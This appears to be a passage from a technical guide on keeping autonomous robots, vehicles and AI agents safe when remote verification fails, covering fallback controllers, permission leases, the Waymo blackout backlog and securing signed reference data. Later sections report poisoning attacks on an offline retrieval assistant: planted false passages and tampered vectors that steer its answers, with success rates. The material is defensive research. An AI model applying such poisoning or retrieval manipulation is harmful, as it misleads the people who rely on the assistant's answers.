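Control engineers use the *Simplex architecture* for machines whose main controller is capable but unproven. A simpler, verified controller serves as a backup, and a decision module switches to it when the main controller is about to do something unsafe. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the arrangement to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the backup doesn't have to do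 the main controller's job. On a delivery robot, it may only need to brake and stand still, which makes it much easier to verify.

The hard part is timing the switch to the backup controller. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes *admissible* states, which satisfy all the safety constraints now, from *recoverable* states, from which the backup can also keep the system safe from then on. A robot moving at 2 m/s towards a road, half a metre from the kerb, is in an admissible state because it is still on the pavement. But the state is not recoverable, because the robot needs a metre to brake and even a perfect backup controller could not stop it before the road.

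The switch must therefore happen while the system is still in a recoverable state. Because the decision module checks only at intervals, engineers add a margin for how far the system can move before the next check. A robot that keeps moving while it waits for a remote verdict needs a similar margin for the timeout. With speed *v*, braking rate *b* and timeout *T*, the robot must send its request at a distance from the kerb of at least

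*vT* + *v*²/(2*b*)

A robot moving at 2 m/s that waits out a 175-millisecond timeout and then brakes at 2 m/s² travels 1.35 metres before it stops. With a one-second timeout, it travels three metres. The designer has to add the distance the robot covers before the brakes grip.

A robot that stops halfway across a road is not safe, so the backup has to be able to reach the far side or go back. The robot should start a crossing only if it can do one of these without the link. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes Simplex variants that take a similar precaution. They verify each sequence of commands while the machine is running and use a stored safe sequence if verification takes too long.

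The decision module must be on the device so that it works when the link is down. The backup should also share as little as possible with the main controller. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) lists shared sensors, power, processors, communication, timing and memory among the things a safety case must examine. If the robot's backup relies on the same camera as its driving software, a dirty lens can disable both.

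In the traditional design, the backup stays in control permanently after a switch. Phan, Grosu and colleagues note in *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) that there had been relatively little work on handing control back. Their version hands control back and also retrains the neural network that made the unsafe proposal. They applied it to systems including a small ground vehicle and an artificial pancreas.

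When the link returns, the machine should be able to make a new request based on its present surroundings, but it should not carry out the action it was holding when the link failed. The Australian haul truck that hit an excavator after its connection returned shows why this matters.

### Rules for vehicles and drones

Section 1e of Germany's Road Traffic Act, as worded in a Bundestag committee document, requires autonomous vehicles to have stable and protected radio links, especially to the *Technical Supervision*, the person who oversees the vehicle remotely. If such a link breaks or someone accesses it without permission, the vehicle must put itself into a minimal-risk state. The response is the same for an accident and an attack, so the vehicle doesn't have to determine which has occurred.

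Applied literally, the rule takes a vehicle out of service even when its driving software works perfectly, so an outage of one mobile network could stop a whole fleet. The stopped vehicles then become a problem themselves. Bitkom's *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a position paper from Germany's digital industry association, objects to a requirement that vehicles in a minimal-risk state be removed from the road immediately. Bitkom wants a practical interpretation in line with the existing rules for conventional vehicles.

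American drone rules rely mostly on keeping the pilot close. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that Part 107 of the federal aviation rules requires most commercial drones to stay within sight unless the operator obtains an individual waiver. Section 107.19 makes the pilot responsible for ensuring that the drone poses no undue hazard if control is lost for any reason. It leaves the choice of manoeuvre to the operator, who might program the drone to hover, return or land.

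Part 108, a new set of rules, is meant to make flights beyond the pilot's sight routine, so what an aircraft does when it loses its link would matter much more. In July, Harrison (2026) reported in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* that the final rule had gone to the White House office that reviews regulations and that its substance was not yet public.

### Switching to a smaller model

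Some systems have to keep working without a connection. In *Disconnected but resilient*, Meyer and Larmanjat (2026) advise Google Cloud's customers to let an agent use a large cloud model while it is connected. When the connection fails, they say, a robot, drone or vehicle should automatically switch to an onboard *distilled* model (a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one) and keep the current context. They call this *graceful degradation*.

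The advice suits a drone that can't simply stop in the air. But the agent becomes less capable just when it loses the remote verifier, and its judgement may get worse too. Meyer and Larmanjat report no measurements of how safely the smaller models act. They acknowledge that devices with limited resources may lack the power for heavy, layered security filters.

In the permissions test described earlier, the smaller guard model did far worse than the larger model in the same family, which gives some reason for concern. Those models were checking other systems' actions, so the result doesn't show how a small model would behave as an agent.

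Suppose, for illustration, that the large model proposes a harmful action once in 1,000 calls and the remote verifier misses 2% of these actions. Harm then occurs in one call in 50,000. If the small model proposes harmful actions three times as often and the local check misses 10% of them, harm occurs in about one call in 3,300. This is fifteen times as often, because the threefold increase in harmful proposals is multiplied by the fivefold increase in the miss rate. Keeping the context can increase the risk further, because any injected instructions in it pass to a model that may be less able to resist them.

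A designer can still follow the advice by reducing the agent's permissions at the same moment. Meyer and Larmanjat recommend fixed interlocks between the model and its tools. If a coding agent tries to delete a file system, or a robot arm tries to leave its permitted area, the interlock trips and the agent falls back to a safe state. These interlocks need no connection and very little computing power. In the example above, the reduced permissions would have to prevent about 14 of every 15 harmful actions that now get through just to bring the harm back to its old level.

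### How long a lease should last

Too short a lease stops useful work during brief outages, and too long a lease lets the local system keep using a permission that the remote verifier would have withdrawn. Suppose the operator's system gives the robot a ten-minute lease for two side streets and renews it every minute. When the link fails, the robot has between nine and ten minutes left. A lease of length *L*, renewed every *r*, is certain to cover outages up to *L* − *r*. If the operator withdraws a permission during an outage, the local system can keep using it for at most *L*.

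People working on browser security arrived at a similar idea. Langley suggested making certificates valid for only a few days, so that a stolen key would soon be useless even if nobody revoked the certificate. Feisty Duck's *The Slow Death of OCSP* reports that Let's Encrypt planned to offer certificates that last six days. An attacker who blocks every message to the victim can't extend such a certificate, just as an attacker who cuts the robot's link can't extend its lease.

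A time limit alone may allow too much, because a fast agent can do a lot in ten minutes. The lease should also name the permitted actions and, where it makes sense, limit their number. It must outlast any action that the system can't safely interrupt, so a robot that needs 15 seconds to cross shouldn't start with ten seconds left. The device also needs a clock that the local system can't set back.

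When a developer is on a ten-hour flight, the employer could lease the coding agent permission to edit one project and run its tests. The agent can't publish code from the plane, but it can prepare changes for the shared repository. The lease should not cover publishing those changes after landing, which needs a fresh remote check.

On the ship, the lease has to cover the planned voyage and some delay, perhaps 60 days for a 40-day trip. The crew may still need help when the lease expires, so the assistant should lose only its riskier functions. It could keep showing pages from the manuals, with the date the office last confirmed them, but stop proposing settings.

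### Reconnecting and reconciling the logs

When the link returns, the device should report what it did before making new requests. For each action, the record must include the time, the evidence, the local verdict, the lease that permitted it and the version of the reference data. The remote verifier can then check the record with its own verification logic for actions it would have refused.

Those disagreements can come from a faulty local check or from stale reference data, which need different repairs. If the action was wrong according to the data on the device, the check is faulty. If it was wrong only according to newer data, the check worked properly, and a shorter lease or a wider safety margin may help. In either case, someone should undo what can still be undone, for example by removing a package or changing a password.

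Most requests made before the outage should expire, because the facts behind them have changed. Sometimes the server received the request but its reply was lost. The repository may then have already accepted the agent's code, and resending the request could repeat the action. Giving each request a unique number lets the server recognise the repeat.

Reporting can also fail while verdicts still get through. Microsoft's *Protect your environment in real-time during agent runtime* describes such a case in Microsoft Defender, one of the services that can check Copilot Studio's tool calls. If an administrator hasn't connected a certain component, Defender still blocks suspicious actions, but the alerts don't appear in its portal. Security staff who see no alerts could conclude that nothing happened.

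### Cutting the link as a test

A setting labelled "block" shows only the intended behaviour, so a tester has to check the actual behaviour by interrupting the connection during normal work and watching the enforcement point. The test actions should be harmless and leave a visible trace, such as writing a file with a particular name.

| Interruption | What the tester should see |
|---|---|
| The reply arrives just after the timeout | The chosen response happens on time, and a late approval releases nothing |
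| The server returns an error, or a hotel network returns its login page | The device doesn't mistake the reply for an approval |
| Requests get through but replies don't | No action runs twice after a retry |
| The link fails at the worst moment, such as halfway across a road | The system reaches its safe state without help |
| The outage lasts longer than the lease | The extra permissions end on time |
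| The link returns during a backup manoeuvre | The machine finishes the manoeuvre and makes a new request |
| The agent itself tries to cut the link | The attempt fails, or gains the agent no permissions |

In Copilot Studio, an administrator can test the blocking setting by connecting a test service that waits two seconds before replying, selecting the setting, and asking an agent to use a harmless tool. If the tool runs, the setting does not cover late replies. The administrator also needs to repeat the test with the service returning an error, since the software may handle errors differently.

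Robot tests should start on a closed course, because a failed test on a real road could cause the accident the backup is meant to prevent. The ship's crew can test the assistant in port by disconnecting it from the office and setting a test copy's clock past the end of the lease. The office can then compare the log with the crew's notes while everyone involved is still easy to reach.

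## Planning for many systems asking at once

A remote verifier can be online and still answer too late if too many systems send it requests at once. This happened to Waymo's driverless taxis in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city and many traffic lights went dark. The verifier was a team of people.

### The San Francisco blackout

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car sometimes asks remote staff to confirm that it may cross and waits at the junction for an answer. Three days after the blackout, Waymo said in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the blackout. It also said that a spike in confirmation requests had created a backlog, and that the delayed answers had added to the congestion.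 Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution during its early deployment and was adapting them to a larger fleet.

In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars spent some time in the blackout area between noon and 11 p.m. It said the cars had little trouble for the first few hours, but at about 5 p.m. requests rose far above their usual level, and at about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended the service. The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of being unable to proceed without outside help. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo cautions that the count includes stops in ordinary congestion. Three weeks earlier, the company had declined to give the number, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*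 (2026).

City officials described a worse evening. At a hearing in March, the head of the emergency management department said problems with the cars began almost immediately, The Voice of San Francisco reports. Her staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. According to *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a summary by the county's transport authority (SFCTA), Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, which fits the filing's figure of just under 4% of stops. The authority also writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it probably confused stops with vehicles.

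It is unclear how much mobile-network trouble contributed. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* reports that the blackout knocked out cellular networks, but doesn't name them or give a duration. Experts quoted there suspected that the cars had lost contact with remote staff, but they spoke before Waymo had explained the backlog. Waymo's answer to the regulator about the causes doesn't mention lost connections. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith offered three guesses: a loss of wireless service, cars rejecting the remote staff's recommendations, and a poor system for handling more requests than the staff could answer. Waymo has since confirmed that there were too many requests, though not how well it managed the queue.

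Waymo now has an alert for sudden surges in requests about dark traffic signals and can mark a region as blacked out. A Waymo director told the hearing that cars with this information "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, two safety researchers argue that operators should need additional permits once their fleets pass a certain size. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University says a company that handles a blackout badly should have to prove it can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings of George Mason University calls for federal rules on remote operations, with backup staff for catastrophic failures.

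### Why average load misleads

Suppose 500 delivery robots each send one request an hour and an operator takes 30 seconds to answer each one. Eight operators can answer 960 requests an hour, nearly twice the 500 that arrive, which seems like plenty. If the robots send requests independently of each other, only about 7% of requests arrive when every operator is busy, and an hour with more than 600 requests occurs less than once in ten years.

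A blackout makes all the robots uncertain for the same reason, so their requests arrive together. If each robot now asks ten times an hour, 5,000 requests arrive an hour, and the backlog at first grows by 4,040 an hour, or 67 a minute. Three such hours a year would raise the yearly average only from 500 requests an hour to about 501.5, so a manager who plans by the average would not notice them.

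An event that makes many systems ask at once can also reduce the capacity to answer them. A power cut shuts down mobile base stations once their backup batteries run out, and it can also affect the operator's own buildings. Waymo began recalling cars at about 3 p.m. on the day of the blackout because its facilities had lost power.

Systems in a fleet also share software and servers, which can fail even when nothing unusual is happening on the roads. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on the roads of Wuhan, and police blamed a "system failure" (Reuters, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026). Police reported no injuries, although videos showed that other vehicles had run into some of the stopped cars (Wang, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, 2026). Analysts suggested that a fault in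 cloud communication or in the cars' algorithms triggered a safety stop in many of them at once (TechNode, *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays*, 2026), but investigators had not yet established the cause. China later suspended new robotaxi licences (Semafor, *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure*, 2026). Nothing published so far points to a backlog of requests, so the outage is evidence of a shared failure but not of an overloaded verifier.

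A single event can also cause many coding agents to send requests at once. If a popular software package releases an update, thousands of laptops may query the policy server about it within minutes. After a server outage, every laptop may reconnect at the same moment and send its queued requests.

### What the simple queue leaves out

The backlog of robots can't keep growing by 4,040 an hour, because a robot doesn't send new requests while it waits for an answer. If each robot travels for six minutes on average between requests, the backlog levels off when the robots send 960 requests an hour, the rate at which the operators answer them. At that rate, 96 robots are moving (960 × 0.1 hours) and the other 404 are standing still. Each stop lasts 404/960 of an hour, or about 25 minutes. The fleet would be close to this state within a quarter of an hour.

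| Situation (illustrative) | Robots standing still | Length of each stop |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day, one request an hour | 4 | 30 seconds |
| Blackout, ten requests an hour | 404 | 25 minutes |
| Blackout, with 16 operators instead of 8 | 308 | 10 minutes |
| Blackout, with half of the requests removed | 308 | 19 minutes |
| Blackout, with nine-tenths of the requests removed | 4 | 30 seconds |

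Doubling the staff or halving the requests still leaves more than 300 robots at a standstill. To get rid of the queue, the company needs roughly five times the staff or a fifth of the requests.

A real surge could be worse than this. An operator who has to judge a chaotic junction in the dark may need much longer than 30 seconds, and a weak network slows the video. Stopped vehicles also block others, which then ask for help too. Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in the pictures from San Francisco. Even after the lights come back, the operators in the example need almost 40 minutes to clear the queue, unless the robots withdraw requests that no longer matter.

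Outsiders can't do this calculation for a real fleet. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives about 70 remote staff on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. But all seven companies questioned for *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, refused to disclose how often their cars need help. Waymo publishes its network delay, a median of 150 milliseconds each way to its American centres and 250 to those abroad. Even the slower round trip takes half a second, so on the evening of the blackout nearly all of a two-minute wait for an answer would have been spent in the queue.

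### Remedies and their costs

A company could keep enough staff for the busiest hour, but most of them would have nothing to do for the rest of the year. Staff trained for other jobs can handle some of the extra requests if they practise regularly.

Ranking requests by risk lets the available staff handle the most dangerous ones first. A car in the path of an ambulance should come before one parked at the kerb, and Waymo told the San Francisco hearing that it was creating such a triage system. Smith points out that clearing a jam may require freeing particular cars before others, which is difficult if the software treats every car as independent. Ranking adds no capacity, so low-ranked requests wait longer. The verifier should also work out the rank itself, from facts such as a vehicle's position, because a local system could mark all its requests as urgent, as a coding agent might if it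 followed injected instructions.

*Load shedding* means refusing some requests immediately so that the verifier can answer the others in time. In the example, the operators would have to refuse about four of every five requests when the surge begins. A robot that receives a refusal within a second can turn back or choose another route, whereas a robot in the queue stands still for 25 minutes. The refusal must count as a missing verdict, never as an approval. How much load shedding helps depends on the fallback on the device, because a robot without one will only stop sooner.

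Many requests in a surge are nearly identical. If 5,000 requests concern the traffic lights at 50 junctions, an operator can decide once per junction that the lights are out and that it works as a four-way stop. That decision doesn't cover approaching traffic, such as a cyclist, so each robot still has to check for that itself. Answers about software packages are easier to share because the policy server can look up an exact version once and send the verdict to every laptop that asked. A wrong shared answer reaches the whole fleet, so shared answers need a narrow scope and an early expiry.

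Devices can make an overload worse by resending requests. If every device sends an unanswered request three more times, 5,000 requests can become 20,000. Engineers usually limit the number of retries and make the device wait longer before each one, for example one second, then two, then four. They also add a random amount to each wait, so that devices that failed together don't all retry together. These waits can leave a device idle after the verifier recovers, for up to a minute if it has just begun a 60-second wait. When human operators handle the requests, a repeated request should keep its place in the queue and not create a second entry.

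Waymo's main remedy was to send the cars information about regional outages, which makes many of the requests unnecessary. An outage notice may arrive late or cover the wrong streets, and the blackout may also damage the network that carries it. The company should therefore send the notice at the first sign of trouble and give it an expiry time. The cars also need a way to verify the notice, because a false one would make a whole fleet stop requesting confirmation.

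The outage notice works because it also lets the car make a decision that it used to refer to a person. This shortens the queue more than anything else, but it removes a check.

### Evidence before removing a confirmation

Before a company removes a remote confirmation, it should measure how much the confirmation helps. Before each answer arrives, the vehicle can record what it would do without it. The company can then count how often the operators overruled the vehicle and how often they were right to do so. It should also count the mistakes that operators introduced, since removing the confirmation would also remove those. For example, Senator Markey's office cites a US National Transportation Safety Board investigation, which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

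A high rate of agreement between operator and vehicle proves little by itself, because an operator who approves every request to go would also have one. The company can test for this by mixing in recorded scenes where the vehicle's plan was wrong.

Waymo's 7,000 crossings are weaker evidence than they may seem. Some followed a remote confirmation, but Waymo didn't say how many. Even if the cars had made every crossing alone and without a collision, the 3/*n* rule would only show that the collision rate was below about one in 2,300, which would still allow three collisions on another day like it. The crossings also took place in one city on one day, so they aren't independent. Waymo may well have better unpublished data.

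The evidence has to come from the conditions in which the vehicle will decide alone. How it handles a quiet junction with a broken light on a sunny morning is a poor predictor of how it will handle a gridlocked city at night. Police officers directed traffic by hand at some San Francisco junctions, and a car can't use a notice about a regional outage to interpret an officer's wave.

Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that the robotaxi and the remote assistant should be judged on whether they are acceptably safe in combination. On an ordinary day, a confirmation takes a few seconds and may prevent a crash, but in a blackout, waiting for one can leave a car in front of a fire engine. It therefore makes sense to remove the confirmation only inside the marked region while the outage lasts, and to have staff review a sample of the unconfirmed crossings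 afterwards.

Improving the vehicle before withdrawing a check is safer than withdrawing the check first. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, the robotaxi developer Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% after its cars got better at changing lanes and avoiding objects. These are shares of all remote interactions, so they don't show whether the cars ask for help less often overall.

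### A test in which every device asks at once

The tester should have all the devices send requests within the same minute, because a load test that spreads them evenly over an hour will not reveal this problem. The requests should continue for several hours so that the test includes a change of shift. Simulated robots can send recorded scenes to real operators on a separate copy of the system, while the real fleet keeps running with its own staff. Halfway through, the tester should slow the network or cut off part of it.

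The results to record are the longest wait for a high-risk request, the number of vehicles stopped in dangerous places, the number of retries, and the time taken to clear the queue after the surge ends. The longest wait is needed because the average could look acceptable even if one waiting vehicle blocked an ambulance.

Emergency services should take part in drills, because both the telephone hotline and the remote staff were overloaded during the San Francisco blackout. Koopman suggested that Waymo hold mock disaster drills at its test sites and invite city officials. Two months before the blackout, law professor Matthew Wansley and his co-author had proposed that regulators require companies to join emergency simulations, according to Smart Cities Dive.

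For the coding agents, the employer can delete the stored verdicts on a few hundred test laptops and have them all request packages at nine o'clock. Some of the requests should be for the same package and others for different ones. If every laptop requests the same package, the server needs only one lookup, and the test will be far too easy.

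## Keeping the reference data genuine and current

The outage notice that Waymo sends its cars is reference data, and so are the coding agent's list of approved packages and the pump limits in the ship's manuals. Publishers usually protect such data with a digital signature, but Feretzakis and Papaspyridis point out that a signature settles only one of three questions:

- *Authenticity*: did the data come from the authorised publisher, and is it unchanged since the publisher signed it?
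- *Freshness*: is it the newest version?
- *Truth*: is what it says correct?

A signature establishes authenticity. The ship's manual with the old 8-bar pump limit would pass that test.

### A safe update, step by step

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis bundled documents into a *knowledge pack* for their offline assistant on a Raspberry Pi. The pack contains text passages, a search index and a *manifest*, which lists each file's hash and the facts the device needs to evaluate the update. The publisher signs only the manifest, but that signature protects every file because any change to a file changes its hash.

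Suppose the ship's computer holds pack 40 and the office delivers pack 41. The computer should then:

1. Read which signing key the manifest names, and confirm that the device trusts this key and that the publisher has not revoked it.
2. Verify the signature with that key and no other.
3. Compute the hash of each file and compare it with the manifest.
4. Confirm that the pack's sequence number is higher than 40.
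5. Confirm that the pack has not passed its expiry time.
6. Confirm that the pack suits the software and equipment on board.
7. Switch to the new pack and record 41 as the installed number.

If any of the first six steps fails, the computer keeps pack 40 and reports why.

The compatibility step matters because the search index consists of *vectors*, which are lists of numbers that an *embedding model* computes from passages so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. Vectors from different models are not comparable, so an index from the wrong model would return the wrong passages. *RFC 9124* (Moran, Tschofenig and Birkholz), an Internet Engineering Task Force guide to update manifests for small connected devices, describes the related danger of a valid update for the wrong type of device. For example, the ship could receive a genuine pack meant for a sister ship with a different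 pump, so the manifest should also name the equipment.

The words "and no other" in the second step reflect a mistake that Feretzakis and Papaspyridis reported in their first verifier. The verifier accepted a signature from any key in its store, including an old, revoked one, but checked revocation only for the key named in the manifest. An attacker with the revoked key could therefore sign a pack with it and name the current key in the manifest. They found the flaw during review, tied both checks to the same key, added this attack to the test set and repeated all the update tests.

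### What the checks caught on a Raspberry Pi

The repeated tests used a valid pack, nine attacks and a pack with false content. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis compared the layered verifier, which checks everything in the list above except the equipment, with a simpler one that checks only the signature and hashes. Both rejected a pack with a modified passage, a pack with an index from a different build and a pack signed with an unknown key. The layered verifier also rejected the other six attacks, which the simpler one accepted.

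| Attack that passed the signature and hash checks | Why the layered verifier rejected it |
|---|---|
| An older pack | Its sequence number was not higher |
| The current version, issued again | Its sequence number was not higher |
| An expired pack | Its expiry time had passed |
| A pack for a different embedding model | The installed model was incompatible |
| A pack signed with a revoked key | The publisher had revoked the key |
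| A pack signed with a revoked key but naming the current one | The signature failed with the named key |

The extra checks took almost no time. Checking the signature and hashes took a median of 4.4 milliseconds in the main experiment. In the update tests, the layered verifier took 4.55 milliseconds on the valid pack, compared with 4.53 for the simpler one. The files were already in memory, so a large pack on a slow disk would take longer. Computing vectors for the pack's 950 passages took the device almost 29 minutes, so a publisher would normally send them ready-made.

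The tests relied on the assumptions that an attacker cannot reset the stored sequence number, that the device activates exactly the files it verified, and that a crash halfway through does no damage. A designer has to check each assumption. For example, an engineer who restores the ship's computer from an old backup may also restore an old sequence number, and the computer would then accept packs it should refuse.

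### Rollback, freezing and separate signing roles

The Update Framework's *Security* page defines a *rollback attack* as one in which an attacker offers a device files older than those it has already seen. In a *freeze attack*, the attacker keeps offering the files the device already has, which hides any newer ones. A rising sequence number stops rollback but not freezing, because the number doesn't go down when the same files are repeated. The device can detect a freeze only if the files have an expiry time.

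Moran and colleagues describe a case between the two that fits a ship's situation well. The attacker finds a device that has been offline for a long time and sends it an update newer than the installed one but older than the latest. If the ship holds pack 40 and the office has reached pack 47, the computer would accept pack 43, even if pack 46 withdrew a dangerous repair procedure. Before loading a pack in port, the chief engineer can phone the office for the latest pack number.

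The Update Framework (TUF) is a published specification for defending software updates against these attacks. It divides signing among four roles, each with its own keys, so an attacker who steals one key gains little.

| Role | What it signs | Where its keys should be |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys that each role may use | Offline |
| Targets | The hashes and sizes of the files | Offline |
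| Snapshot | The version number of every targets list | Offline |
| Timestamp | The hash of the latest snapshot, signed again at short intervals | Online, in an automated process |

The device checks the root list, then the timestamp, the snapshot, the targets list and finally the file. The snapshot prevents an attacker from combining a new list of pump limits with an old repair manual that never belonged with it. A role can require several signatures, for example from two of three people. The targets role can also delegate part of its authority, so the office could let the pump's manufacturer sign pump manuals but not engine manuals.

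The timestamp key is the easiest to steal because it has to be online. A thief could use it to make an old snapshot look current until that snapshot expired, but could not use it to get the device to accept a new file.

An attacker who obtains more keys can try a *fast-forward attack*, which raises the version numbers so high that every later genuine update looks like a rollback. To recover, the holders of the root keys replace the timestamp and snapshot keys, and each device then deletes its stored timestamp and snapshot. A scheme with a single sequence number needs a similar way to recover.

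Replacing the root keys takes more care on a device that is rarely online. A threshold of the old keys and a threshold of the new keys must both sign each new root list, and the device must process every version in order. If the office has changed its root keys three times since the ship's last transfer, the next transfer must include all three new root lists.

Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls the regular re-signing "by far the most controversial part" of the framework, because it addresses a fairly narrow threat. For safety data, the threat is broader than it sounds, since an attacker who hides a single withdrawal notice can keep a dangerous procedure in use. How much re-signing helps depends on the connection. A laptop can require a timestamp less than a day old, which limits a freeze to a day. The ship's data has to remain valid for the whole voyage, so a 60-day expiry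 lets an attacker freeze it for up to 60 days.

TUF leaves the application to decide what happens when data expires. A sensible rule is to keep enforcing old prohibitions but stop relying on old permissions. An expired blocklist still covers packages that were malicious last month, but an expired list of approved packages may include one that someone has since found to be dangerous.

*Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) notes that TUF's threat model assumes a single trusted repository and does not tie package names to a particular registry. A developer's laptop may use both the company's registry and a public one, and a stranger could publish a package with an internal tool's name on the public registry. The approved list should therefore record each package's source and hash as well as its name.

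### Expiry when the clock may be wrong

An expiry time is only as reliable as the clock the device checks it against. Uptane, a version of TUF for vehicles, describes the two possible errors. If the clock is too far ahead, valid data looks expired and the vehicle can't update. If it is too far behind, an attacker can pass off old data as current.

NCC Group's *Time as an attack surface* notes that many cheap devices have imprecise clocks and that software can set a clock forwards or backwards. Imprecision matters little here, because a clock that is off by 20 parts per million (an illustrative figure) drifts by less than two minutes in 60 days. The serious errors come from a clock that resets to 1970 after its battery dies, or from someone changing the date.

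Moran and colleagues mainly require that a local clock never run backwards, including across power cuts and updates. A device can enforce part of this by refusing any time earlier than the latest one it has seen in signed data. If pack 41 has a signed date of 1 June, a clock that shows January must be wrong. This check doesn't catch someone who keeps resetting the clock to 2 June, so the device should also count its operating hours and add them to the last trusted time.

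Time from outside the device needs a signature too. Uptane recommends an authenticated network time service and advises against GPS, because attackers often fake civilian GPS signals. This advice is awkward to follow on a ship, where GPS is probably the most convenient source of time.

Moran and colleagues suggest showing the expiry date to the user, who generally knows what day it is. The chief engineer can do this check on board. The check wouldn't work on a laptop if the developer is the one trying to use old data. For that case, they suggest an online source such as a trusted timestamp server.

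### Data that is genuine, current and false

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested false content separately, using a poisoned pack with a valid signature. They chose 30 questions that the assistant's 3-billion-parameter model had answered correctly. For each question, they wrote five short passages that repeated it and gave a wrong answer. They added these 150 passages to the original 950 and signed the result with the publisher's current key.

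The pack passed every check, as expected. Correct answers to the 30 questions fell from 30 to zero. The model gave the planted answer to 14 questions, declined to answer 15 and gave some other answer to one. The false passages filled an average of 2.9 of the three places available for evidence, so the model had almost nothing else to read.

The assistant's other checks did little to stop the planted answers. The retrieval-score gate declines a question when no passage is similar enough to it, but the false passages repeated the question and so scored 0.80 on average, above the threshold of 0.50. The entailment verifier rejected none of the 14 planted answers because the planted passages supported them. A check that searched the passages for the answer's words rejected one.

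The attacker in this experiment chose the targets and fabricated about a seventh of the pack, so it doesn't show how little false text would be enough. A careful editor might also notice 150 passages written to the same pattern. But the experiment does show that the publisher has to establish that the passages are true before signing the pack. Moran and colleagues make the same point about firmware, where an attacker who alters an update before the publisher signs it can do everything the publisher can. Keeping the signing key in special hardware doesn't help if malware on the signing server can submit its own files for signing.

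Automatic screening for false changes has also worked poorly. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) later used a language model to look for updates that contradict existing text, in *Signed but Steerable*. It did worse than chance at finding silent changes of fact, with an AUROC of 0.18, because it rated a near-copy with one altered fact as consistent with the original. Changing a pump limit from 7 bar to 8 would be one such alteration. A simpler check for near-duplicates scored 0.998, but an attacker can defeat it by rewording the whole passage.

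Rules about who may change what were more reliable. In the same study, a single key was enough to add a passage, but replacing or deleting a passage required signatures from several editors. Together with the signature, version and revocation checks, these rules rejected all 12 attacks on the structure of an update. They can't stop someone from adding a false passage without changing the existing text.

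For the ship, the office can list every number that differs between pack 40 and pack 41 and have a second engineer check each one against the manufacturer's document. The manifest should also record the source of each passage, so that someone who doubts an answer at sea can trace it back.

### Vectors that don't match their text

*Signed but Steerable* also examined an attack in which all the text in the pack is harmless. The signature covers both the text and the vectors, but it doesn't show that each vector was computed from the passage beside it. An attacker inside the publisher's organisation could attach a false vector to an innocent passage so that the passage is retrieved for the wrong questions.

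The device can check each vector by recomputing it and comparing the two, but they rarely match exactly, because different processors round numbers differently and many small devices use faster, less precise arithmetic. The check therefore has to accept any vector within some angle of the recomputed one, and an attacker can alter a vector by up to that angle and still pass.

Suppose a question about the feed pump lies at an angle of 40° from the right passage and 46° from the next-best one. If the device accepts vectors that are up to 8° off, the attacker can turn the second passage's vector to 38° from the question, and it now ranks first. In general, with θ_g as the angle to the right passage, θ_c as the angle to its closest competitor and α as the tolerance, the attack works when

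θ_c − θ_g < α

The left-hand side is the question's *margin*. A question is open to attack if its margin is below α, so an operator can calculate the share of vulnerable questions from honest data without running any attacks. On a set of 300 questions, this prediction matched simulated attacks exactly.

The table shows the results for two embedding models on several thousand questions about Wikipedia passages. It includes only questions for which the right passage ranked first before the attack.

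| Tolerance | Open to attack, BGE-M3 | Open to attack, MiniLM |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04° (rounding differences between processor types) | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 2.6° | 25% | 17% |
| 8.1° | 75% | 55% |
| 25.3° (coarse 8-bit arithmetic) | 100% | 98% |

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis measured the 25.3° tolerance for MiniLM, the smaller model, so the BGE-M3 figure in that row shows only what the same tolerance would allow. They assumed an attacker who knows the exact question. An attacker who knew only other questions about the same passage would still succeed for 81% of questions with BGE-M3 and 44% with MiniLM at that tolerance.

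Compressed vector databases have the same weakness, because an audit has to tolerate the errors that compression introduces. In a 57,638-document database that used one common kind of compression, all 60 tampered vectors passed the audit, and the attacker's document ranked first for a quarter of the target questions.

To measure the effect on answers, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis added a note to the Raspberry Pi's documents saying that the requested information was not in the collection. With a tolerance of 25.3°, they could get the note to the model for 94% of questions. Correct answers fell from 75% to 39%, and refusals rose from 13% to 50%. With a tolerance of 2.6°, the note reached the model for only 2% of questions, and 74% of answers were correct. A small tolerance therefore protects well against an off-topic note, but much less well against a passage that was already close to being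 retrieved, such as the manual for a similar pump.

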